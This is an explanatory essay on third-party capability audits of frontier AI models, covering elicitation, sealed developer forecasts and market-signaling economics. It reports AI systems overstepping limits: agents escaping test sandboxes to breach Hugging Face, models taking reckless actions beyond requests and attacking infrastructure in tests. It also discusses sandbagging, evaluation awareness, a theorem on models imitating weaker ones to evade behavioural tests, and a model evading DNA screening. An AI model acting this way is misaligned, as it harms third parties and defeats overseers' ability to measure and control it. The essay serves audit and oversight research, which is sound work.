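# Third-party audits of AI capabilities when developers do not fully know their own models

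## What a capability audit is and what its result can prove

In a capability audit, a body independent of the developer assesses what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The auditor gives the model tasks, such as answering hard virology questions or breaking into a computer system, and reports how far it got. Developers run such tests themselves, but a customer or a regulator has reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six AI companies were at the White House at the end of September 2026 to sign a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

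AI developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it, and sometimes only after release. This is unusual, because in most trades that use inspectors, only the seller knows the goods.

The terminology of AI auditing is unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures the properties of a model or its maker, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both, and an audit is an assessment that follows a systematic, evidence-based process to give assurance. The paper proposes audits of whole companies, with graded levels of assurance, that include information security and how managers make safety decisions. A capability audit is narrower and concerns the model.

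### One audit from request to report

A capability audit has three parties. The developer builds the model and decides who gets access to it. The auditor tests it. The relying party acts on the result. Brundage and colleagues mention users, insurers, investors and policymakers as relying parties, and a rival developer may be one too. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same arrangement for certification, with an applicant, an assessor and an audience, but adds a certifier who grants or withholds the certificate. The audit described below has no certifier; the auditor publishes findings, and readers draw their own conclusions.

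SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology and what someone could do with that knowledge. In 2026 it audited GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest flagship, before OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on 26 June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the findings.

A capability audit begins with a request for access. Under its published rules, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what an attacker would have after bypassing the protections. The developer also sets terms. OpenAI, for example, requires its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, offers payment that never depends on the result, and reviews and approves what they publish.

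For this audit, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries and supplied several snapshots of the model. OpenAI said one was representative of the launch version. Another was a "railfree" variant of that snapshot, which had neither the outside filters nor a trained habit of refusing. OpenAI also suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

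SecureBio then tested the model on four sets of difficult questions. On three sets, the launch candidate beat every model SecureBio had previously tested, and on all four it beat every human expert. It scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. Three longer exercises required the model to plan steps, write code and run software. In one, it rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and recovered on average 82% of the original tools' performance. SecureBio's scientists also questioned the railfree variant by hand. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, but still needed human judgement.

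SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication. The developer may point out confidential business information, but SecureBio's rules do not allow it to cut a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio then publishes separately from the developer so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

OpenAI itself was one of the parties relying on the result. SecureBio wrote that it expected its analysis to help the company deploy models with less risk of biological misuse. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise lists extra expertise among the reasons to bring in outsiders, along with confirming the developer's claims. A company would not need extra expertise if it only wanted confirmation of what it already knew.

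### Capability, propensity and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy that says a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The condition that it "tried" separates capability from propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system "tends" to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one.

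Capability and propensity are hard to separate in a score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in their performance on tasks. A model that holds back an answer out of caution can therefore get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.

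Safeguards need a different kind of test. They are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that limit users' access to a model's abilities. SecureBio tests them with BioTIER, which scores a model on which questions it declines and which it answers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one group of prompts that models should refuse for everyone, 149 on dual-use research that they should refuse for the general public but permit for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that they should always answer. A model with no knowledge of biology could do well on the refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has extensive knowledge of it, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones.

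Many audits mix capability, safeguards and propensity, often unintentionally. On a protein-design exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed every other model on the tasks it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps, so a single overall score would combine its skill with its refusals. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals invalidated and state whether a test supports a claim about capability, safeguards or how models compare. It sets propensity aside as needing more work. SecureBio kept capability and safeguards separate in its earlier audit of GPT-5.5. It reported strong capabilities but said it was uncertain whether a determined user could break the safeguards, because it had not tested this systematically.

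### Abilities to show and abilities to hide

Developers want their models to have some abilities and not others. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in about half the time per task. Its safety overview for the same launch reported that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside audit, supports that finding, reporting that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

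A developer has less reason to push for a high score on cyberattack, which brings expense and restrictions, than on computer use, which wins customers. The main risk for anyone relying on an audit is therefore that it understates dangerous capabilities and overstates the ones the developer wants to show. Overstatement can happen when a model exploits shortcuts in a test. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. OpenAI recounts that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but that it fell to about 6 hours when successes found on review to have exploited such shortcuts were excluded.

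What the developer gains or loses by a particular claim is a better guide to which case applies than the subject of the test. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, is valuable to people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI included a result on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, in its launch claims for Astra.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

The central limit on capability tests is that they give a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) stated this early and plainly. If a model completes a task, the auditor knows that it can do at least that much. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, the auditor may have set it up badly, or it may have sandbagged, that is, deliberately underperformed.

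A little notation makes the point exact. Let s(e) be the model's success rate under a setup e, where e covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and any further training. What a determined user could get from the model is the maximum of s(e) over every setup within that user's reach. The auditor has tried only some of those setups, and so, chance aside:

maximum of s(e) over the setups tried ≤ maximum of s(e) over the setups within reach

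The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. The auditor can measure the left side only.

An audit can greatly underestimate what a model can do. In an example that Barnett and Thiergart use, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

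In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that if performance is still improving as testers put in more effort, the result is "only a lower-bound estimate". It cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off at the largest budget tried.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the lower bound "a commonplace" and adds a limit that comes from the evaluator. He describes each party by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. A model that can draw all of its evaluator's distinctions and more can always treat different inputs as the same and answer like a weaker model. But a model cannot fake a distinction that only its evaluator can draw, because it gives the same answer to both inputs, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. No behavioural test can therefore detect a perfect imitation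 of a weaker model, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. This theorem covers only what is possible, assuming the model can compute whatever disguise it needs, and does not estimate how likely a real model is to do so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experimenters have observed sandbagging. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove the ability. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, though its reasoning showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples.

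Successes also need careful interpretation. A success counts only if the model did the task itself, which is why METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4. It is also evidence mainly about the task tested. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts about 60% on similar questions, but is less informative about performance on a real network. The word "reliably" in the philosophers' definition suits dangerous capabilities poorly, since an attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only once.

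A test that fails to elicit a dangerous capability can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse by humans, the auditor only needs to get more out of the model than any attacker could, not find the limit of its capabilities. An auditor with a version free of safety training has an advantage over attackers, as long as nobody steals the model. They doubt that current audits meet this standard, and a state's intelligence service may well outdo any auditor. But an audit can in principle support the claim that the auditor tried harder than a criminal group plausibly could and still failed to elicit the capability. The strength of that claim depends partly on how much time the auditor had. NPR reports that SecureBio got four business days with Astra before release. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

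The audit of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the asymmetry. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The safeguarded launch candidate refused. The railfree variant reliably found a known method that evades one commercial screening algorithm, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. If OpenAI had supplied only the launch candidate, SecureBio would have recorded no successes on this task, and a reader could have mistaken that for inability.

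### When the developer does not know either

Adverse selection is the distortion that arises when one side of a deal knows more than the other and decides whether to take part. People who know that their teeth are bad are the most eager to buy dental insurance, so the insurer pays out more than it planned and raises the price, and people with sound teeth drop out. A signal is an act by the better-informed side that persuades because it would be harder or more expensive for someone with something worse to offer. A ten-year guarantee signals that a washing machine is sturdy, because the maker of a flimsy one would have to pay for many repairs. A certificate is a statement that something meets a set standard, usually made by a third party who has checked it, like the hallmark that an assay office stamps on a gold ring.

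Brundage and colleagues see adverse selection in AI, where careful developers pay for safety work and careless ones make similar claims but spend less. Cihon and colleagues say certification can narrow the gap between informed insiders and uninformed outsiders. But all the everyday examples involve an insider who knows the answer, such as a patient who has felt the toothache or a manufacturer who has seen the failure rates.

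With a new AI model, there may be no such insider. OpenAI at first thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and after further evaluations concluded that it was. If the developer does not know the answer either, does an auditor's certificate lose its credibility, or is that when it is most useful?

A developer's limited knowledge of its own model makes an audit less valuable in some ways and more valuable in others. Buyers can usually learn something from whether a seller applies for a certificate, because a seller who knows the goods are bad stays away. A developer that does not know what its model can do reveals little by volunteering for an audit or declining one. It also gives the auditor less guidance, since it cannot recommend a setup it has never found. But a test that tells everyone something new, including the developer, is worth more than one that confirms what the developer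 already knew. Brundage and colleagues put developers' limited understanding of their own systems first among the reasons internal testing falls short, ahead of bad incentives. They also note that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

A developer's ignorance of its own model also removes one ground for suspicion, because the developer cannot steer an auditor away from a weakness it has not noticed. That ignorance weakens the evidence almost only when the model fails a test. If the railfree model gets past a DNA screen, it has shown that it can, regardless of what OpenAI knew beforehand. After a failure, the relying party has to ask how hard the auditor looked and whether anyone, inside or outside the company, knew where to look.

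## Finding out how well the developer knows its own model

Before testing begins, an auditor can partly establish whether anyone at the developer knew where to look for the model's capabilities. A developer can know its model in three ways. It may predict, before training, what abilities training will produce. It may know how the finished model performs on the tests it has run so far. And it may anticipate what customers and attackers will get the model to do after release. A company can be good at one of these and bad at another, so the auditor should ask about each.

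### Why each kind of knowledge is incomplete

A model's abilities are hard to predict because developers don't add them one by one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe training as a process that repeatedly shapes a system, with abilities emerging along the way. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting an untrained model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

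Developers' safety plans still depend on prediction. Under a typical plan, the developer regularly tests for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. If the precursor appears, the developer stops until it has better precautions. This works only if the precursor has to come first and the dangerous ability takes enough further training for a test to take place in between. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. Some third factor could produce both abilities at once.

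Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A month before the announcement, the company had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

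A developer can foresee a capability that it did not explicitly train for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. By the card's account, Anthropic expected a strong model but discovered the leap in cyber skill through testing. An outsider cannot check the claim that this skill was not explicitly trained without seeing the training data, and training a model heavily on code also partly trains it to break code.

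Test results are better evidence than predictions, but a test can be too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in every trial. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model, no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to measure it. In April, Anthropic therefore knew that its model exceeded the existing tests but had no good way to measure by how much. By late May, academics had produced two benchmarks that were hard enough. On one of them, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.

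Tests can also be faulty. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to processing 200,000 tokens at once, although they could handle a million, and grading errors that had marked correct Cybench answers as wrong. The bug did not change its earlier conclusions, but the company acknowledges that oversights found late in the process had put it at risk of underestimating its models. Staff, by contrast, overestimated Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, they claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind.

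The abilities that users will later elicit from a model are the hardest for its developer to know, because they depend on how much effort those users put in. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the number of serious software flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, after Anthropic had given partners access to Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does not attribute all of the increase to the new model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. In that case, models on general sale already had the ability, and the elicitation gap closed only when someone funded the search.

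### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. The company sometimes applies these thresholds as a precaution. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High in biology without firm evidence that the system met the definition.

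GPT-6 Astra went through both stages, first precaution and then finding. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, says the company concluded the night before, after several days of internal tests, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra is at this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

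OpenAI's August statement was a precaution taken while the evidence was incomplete. It assigned the level 25 days later, on 1 September, as a finding about the model. In the meantime, Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

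A reader cannot convert "cannot rule out" into a probability. Suppose that precautions cost C and that treating a Critical model as an ordinary one would cost L. If p is the probability that the model is Critical, and the precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth taking when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If the loss would be fifty times the cost of the precautions, any probability above 2% justifies them. A developer who thinks the chance is 3% and one who thinks it is 90% should both take precautions, and both could truthfully write "cannot rule out".

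A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution also has one less reason to find out what its model can do. Anthropic says that when it already has the safeguards a threshold calls for, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold. For example, it finds it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies strong safeguards regardless. This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, but it doesn't tell an insurer or a regulator whether the model has the ability. An auditor who sees "High" or "Critical" in a developer's documents should ask whether the developer found that the model had the ability or chose the label as a precaution, and how likely it thought the ability was.

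### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July and published a statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct how the company learned of its role in the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were behind the attack.

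According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. So a developer can have the relevant facts on its servers without anyone in charge knowing them.

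The outside review covered a shorter period. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible as an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. An audit limited to models being prepared for release would not have included it.

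Anthropic had already reported a similar problem on a smaller scale. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions that went well beyond what users had asked for. Anthropic writes that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed them internally. Its monitoring had picked up loosely similar behaviour in training, but staff could not tell how this would carry over to real work. Staff also struggled to make automated behaviour tests imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the reckless actions occurred. Anthropic and Google later disclosed incidents involving their own models.

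These cases show that developers did not know how their models would behave, but they are much weaker evidence that developers misjudged what their models could do. OpenAI was testing the models for cyberattack skill at the time and had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to have thought they were poor at hacking. The breach establishes a minimum for the models' ability, but it is unclear whether that minimum was higher than OpenAI's own estimate, because the company had published no estimate precise enough to compare.

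A more capable model can even behave better than a less capable one. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models given very hard or impossible hacking tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

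### Evidence that developers can predict

Developers have large advantages over outsiders. They hold the training data, the logs, the intermediate versions of each model and versions without safeguards. They can also fit formulas to the results of small training runs and use them to forecast a large model's average error, often quite well.

Overall capability has been fairly predictable too. Anthropic keeps an index that combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It describes the past trend for its own models as steady enough that a real departure should stand out. Mythos Preview appears to be such a departure, though with large error bars. Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up range from a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. The company also recalculated the index for each past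 release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first arrives. Testing how well trends forecast requires this kind of check, because a line fitted to known results will match them whether or not it can predict new ones.

Epoch AI built a narrower index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and compared two models with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: one to five months) and that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (three to thirteen months). Extending the trend line would have predicted GPT-5.5's performance fairly well but badly underestimated Mythos Preview's. An average can also hide a jump in one skill, so a model could be on trend across hundreds of tests and still have gained a dangerous ability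 that few of them measure.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company warned future models could reach the level it calls High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. The warning came true, which counts in the company's favour, but it included no probability or date, so no later event could have proved it wrong. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no track records existed for forecasts of this kind. An auditor can start one by asking the developer to give a probability and a date with each forecast.

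### Requesting a sealed forecast

Before testing, the auditor should find out what the developer has seen the model do and what results it expects. The order matters because a forecast made after the results are known is useless, and an auditor who has read the forecast may test less open-mindedly.

1. The auditor requests the developer's internal results for every version of the model, including abandoned runs. Each result should come with its settings: tools, computing budget, text limit and safety filters. The errors that Anthropic found in its own tests were in details like these.
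2. The auditor requests incident logs from the start of training, with the underlying records as well as the summaries. In the OpenAI case, a request limited to the week of the attack would have missed the signs from May.
3. The auditor lists the thresholds that it will test, says exactly what counts as crossing each one, and fixes the version of the model and the effort that it will spend. Some of the tests should be ones the developer has never run, or it can simply copy out its own results.
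4. The developer writes down a probability for each threshold and seals the document.
5. When testing is over, the developer opens the forecast, and the auditor scores it and publishes the score with the findings.

A developer can use a hash to commit to a forecast without revealing it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing the hash, or work back from the hash to the contents. Carlini and colleagues used hashes to commit to findings about software flaws that they could not yet describe in public. With a forecast, the developer needs to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise the auditor could work out a handful of round percentages by trying every combination.

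The Brier score is a standard way to mark forecasts. For each threshold, take the stated probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the model crossed the threshold and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. A developer also does best by answering honestly. If it believes the probability is q but writes p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

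Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance to each of five thresholds, and the auditor finds that the model has crossed two. Each crossed threshold contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the others contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so the score is (2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.33. The developer would have done better by giving 50% each time, which scores 0.25. If its 10% estimates had been sound, its expected score would have been about 0.09. A second developer, whose model also crossed two thresholds, gave 70% to those two and 10% to the rest. It scores 0.042 because it knew which thresholds its model was more likely to have crossed.

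Five forecasts are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the thresholds were independent and 10% was right for each, two or more crossings would still happen about 8% of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since one general improvement can push a model over several at once, and dependence could raise the figure to as much as 25%. The auditor should therefore keep the scores across successive models and treat a single bad score as a reason to look further.

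If the developer's forecasts of its model's abilities were too low, its assurances about abilities that nobody tested deserve less weight, and the auditor has grounds to ask for more time. If the developer put the chance that the model had an ability at 90% and the auditor then failed to find it, the audit may be at fault. The developer may know of a better setup, or the auditor may have received the wrong version of the model.

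A developer that wants its model to look harmless can still forecast low numbers and accept a poor score. It could also make its forecast come true by supplying a weaker version, so the auditor has to settle which version will be tested before the developer forecasts. Even with a sealed forecast, the developer gets credit for a mistake if both it and the auditor overlook an ability, because the score compares the forecast with what the auditor found. The auditor can partly correct for this by also asking for forecasts about what users will do, such as the probability that someone outside the company will publicly demonstrate a given ability within six months of release, and scoring them after that period.

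## Interpreting a developer's decision to be audited, to publish or to stay silent

A relying party often has to judge a model before there is an audit result. It may know only that the developer volunteered for an audit, refused one, published its own tests or said nothing. What it can infer from that choice depends on how well the developer knows its model, which a record of sealed forecasts helps to establish. Economists first worked out how to interpret such choices for sellers who know exactly what they are selling. Some of their conclusions still hold when the seller's knowledge is incomplete, but others reverse.

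### How ignorance can keep a market open

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. People who buy a new car don't know whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but they have a much better idea after driving it for a while. A second-hand buyer can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, and owners of good cars keep them.

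Suppose a car's quality q can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. (Akerlof's scale runs from 0 to 2.) The owner values the car at q and a buyer would value it at 1.5q, so ideally every car would be sold. But at a price of 0.60, only owners who value their cars at 0.60 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.30, so buyers value them at 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 on average. If the price drops to 0.45, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.225 and buyers will pay only about 0.34. At any price, the cars on offer are worth at most three quarters of the price to buyers, so no cars sell.

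If the owners don't know the quality of their own cars either, each expects a quality of 0.50 and will sell for anything above that. Each buyer also expects 0.50 but values a car of that quality at 0.75, so cars sell at a price between 0.50 and 0.75. The adverse selection disappears because nobody knows which cars are good, so nobody holds them back.

Akerlof notes that trade also survives when owners and buyers expect some cars to be better than others, as long as both sides share the same estimate of each car. The same would hold for a developer and its customers if they received an audit report together. If only the developer received it, the audit would create the gap in knowledge that stopped trade in his car market.

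Akerlof saw adverse selection in health insurance too. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65, although demand for health insurance rises with age. He claims only that such statistics do not contradict his theory. The lower coverage could have other causes, such as people losing an employer's group policy when they retire.

In real markets, only some sellers know what their goods are worth. In the car example, trade becomes possible once one seller in five is ignorant. Suppose there are 100 sellers and the price is 0.50. All 20 ignorant sellers accept, and their cars are worth 0.50 on average. The 40 informed sellers whose cars are worth less than 0.50 also accept, and their cars are worth 0.25 on average. The average across all 60 cars is 0.33, and buyers value such a car at 0.50, which equals the price.

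Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, finds that adding uninformed sellers can improve a market or damage it, depending on how much there is to gain from trade and how good the sellers' information is on average. Kessler states in an earlier draft (1996) that market performance generally does not consistently rise or fall as the number of uninformed sellers grows. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, explains that when sellers know more, buyers grow warier and demand falls, but sellers' willingness to sell may change too, so the overall effect can go either way.

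Sellers' ignorance can stop trade altogether. Suppose half the cars are poor, worth nothing to their owners and 0.30 to a buyer, and the other half are good, worth 1 to their owners but only 0.60 to a buyer. Owners who know their car's quality sell the poor cars for up to 0.30. Owners who don't know want at least 0.50, the average value to them, but buyers offer at most 0.45, their own average, so nothing sells. The effect of informing buyers is less ambiguous, since Levin shows that making sellers' private information public always improves trade, as long as buyers want less when the price is higher.

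AI complicates Akerlof's argument in two ways. First, his owners learn about their cars by driving them, and a developer likewise learns about its model by running it and watching what customers do. Unless it monitors use badly, a developer is therefore more like an informed seller a year after release than a week before. Second, Akerlof counts a sale as a success because it benefits buyer and seller. At a price of 0.60, an ignorant buyer overpays 40% of the time and accepts that as a fair gamble, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model never agreed to it. They may be worse off if the market stays open because nobody knows what the models can do than if it closes.

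### What a signal can prove

A seller whom buyers distrust can send a signal, such as a washing-machine maker's ten-year guarantee. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied this idea to education. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be. But if studying is easier for productive people, a wage premium can be large enough to make a degree worthwhile for them and too small to make it worthwhile for anyone else. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of productivity, even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

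A developer could do something similar by promising to pay for the damage from any cyberattack that its model makes possible. Suppose the promise wins business worth 10. A developer expects to pay out 4 if it thinks its model is harmless and 30 if it thinks its model is dangerous, so it will make the promise only if it thinks the model is harmless.

However, a developer makes the promise based on what it believes about its model, and it may be mistaken. *Education as advertisement* (Ishida, 2004) describes standard job-market models as treating productivity as the worker's private information. An AI developer may not have such information about its model. A developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless also expects to pay out 4, so it makes the same promise just as sincerely. The promise would still insure victims, even when it is not good evidence that the model is harmless.

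Suppose that 20% of models have a certain dangerous capability, that developers' beliefs about it are right 70% of the time, and that every developer honestly reports what it believes. Of 1,000 models, 800 lack the capability, and the developers of 560 of them say so. The other 200 have it, but the developers of 60 of those say that they don't. Developers therefore report "not capable" for 620 models and are right about 560 of them. An honest report of "not capable" raises a relying party's confidence that the model lacks the capability only from 80% to about 90%.

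A more expensive signal would not raise confidence in the statement above 90%, even if it removed all doubt about the developer's sincerity. Confidence would rise if developers knew their own models better. If their beliefs were right 95% of the time, the statement would be true in 760 cases out of 770, or 99%.

The direction of a developer's errors matters as well as their number. A developer that never raises a false alarm but overlooks 60% of dangerous capabilities is right 88% of the time overall. When it says "not capable", confidence that the model lacks the capability rises only to 87%, because all the developer's errors are in its "not capable" statements. Developers are likely to err in this direction, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a capability is absent in the way that a working exploit proves it is present.

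A missing signal does not always indicate low quality. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to employers who have some information of their own about applicants, and find that some highly productive workers don't signal because better-informed employers hire them anyway. A developer that sells mainly to security firms that can test models themselves may likewise see little point in a certificate.

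### Why silence is bad news when everyone knows that the developer knows

A developer that can show a good test result doesn't need an expensive gesture to convince others. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how much such disclosure can reveal. Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, covers two ways a seller can inform buyers, of which disclosure is the relevant one here.

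Suppose customers want an ability, such as operating a computer, and its quality can again be anything from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own model's quality, and everyone knows that it does. Publishing costs nothing. A developer can stay silent but cannot lie, because readers can verify what it publishes.

Suppose nobody publishes at first. Readers then assume each model is average, 0.50, and every developer with a better model gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers know the remaining models are all below 0.50 and estimate their average at 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.50 now want to publish too, and the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001.

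The same argument works without the rounds. Suppose that developers below some cutoff t stay silent. Readers value silence at the average of that group:

value of silence = t / 2

For any cutoff t above zero, a developer just below t could get almost t by publishing, which is more than the t / 2 it gets by staying silent. So no such cutoff can last, and everyone publishes except the very worst, a result called unraveling. If a developer published computer-use scores for five models in a row but not for the sixth, a reader who applies this reasoning will conclude that the sixth did badly.

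Unraveling needs all of its assumptions to hold. One of them, as Jiang (2019) states in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, is that the sender can prove any true claim. But someone who has no information usually can't prove that they have none.

### Silence from a developer that may not know

Company managers often withhold information that would move the share price, such as their own earnings forecasts. One explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model.

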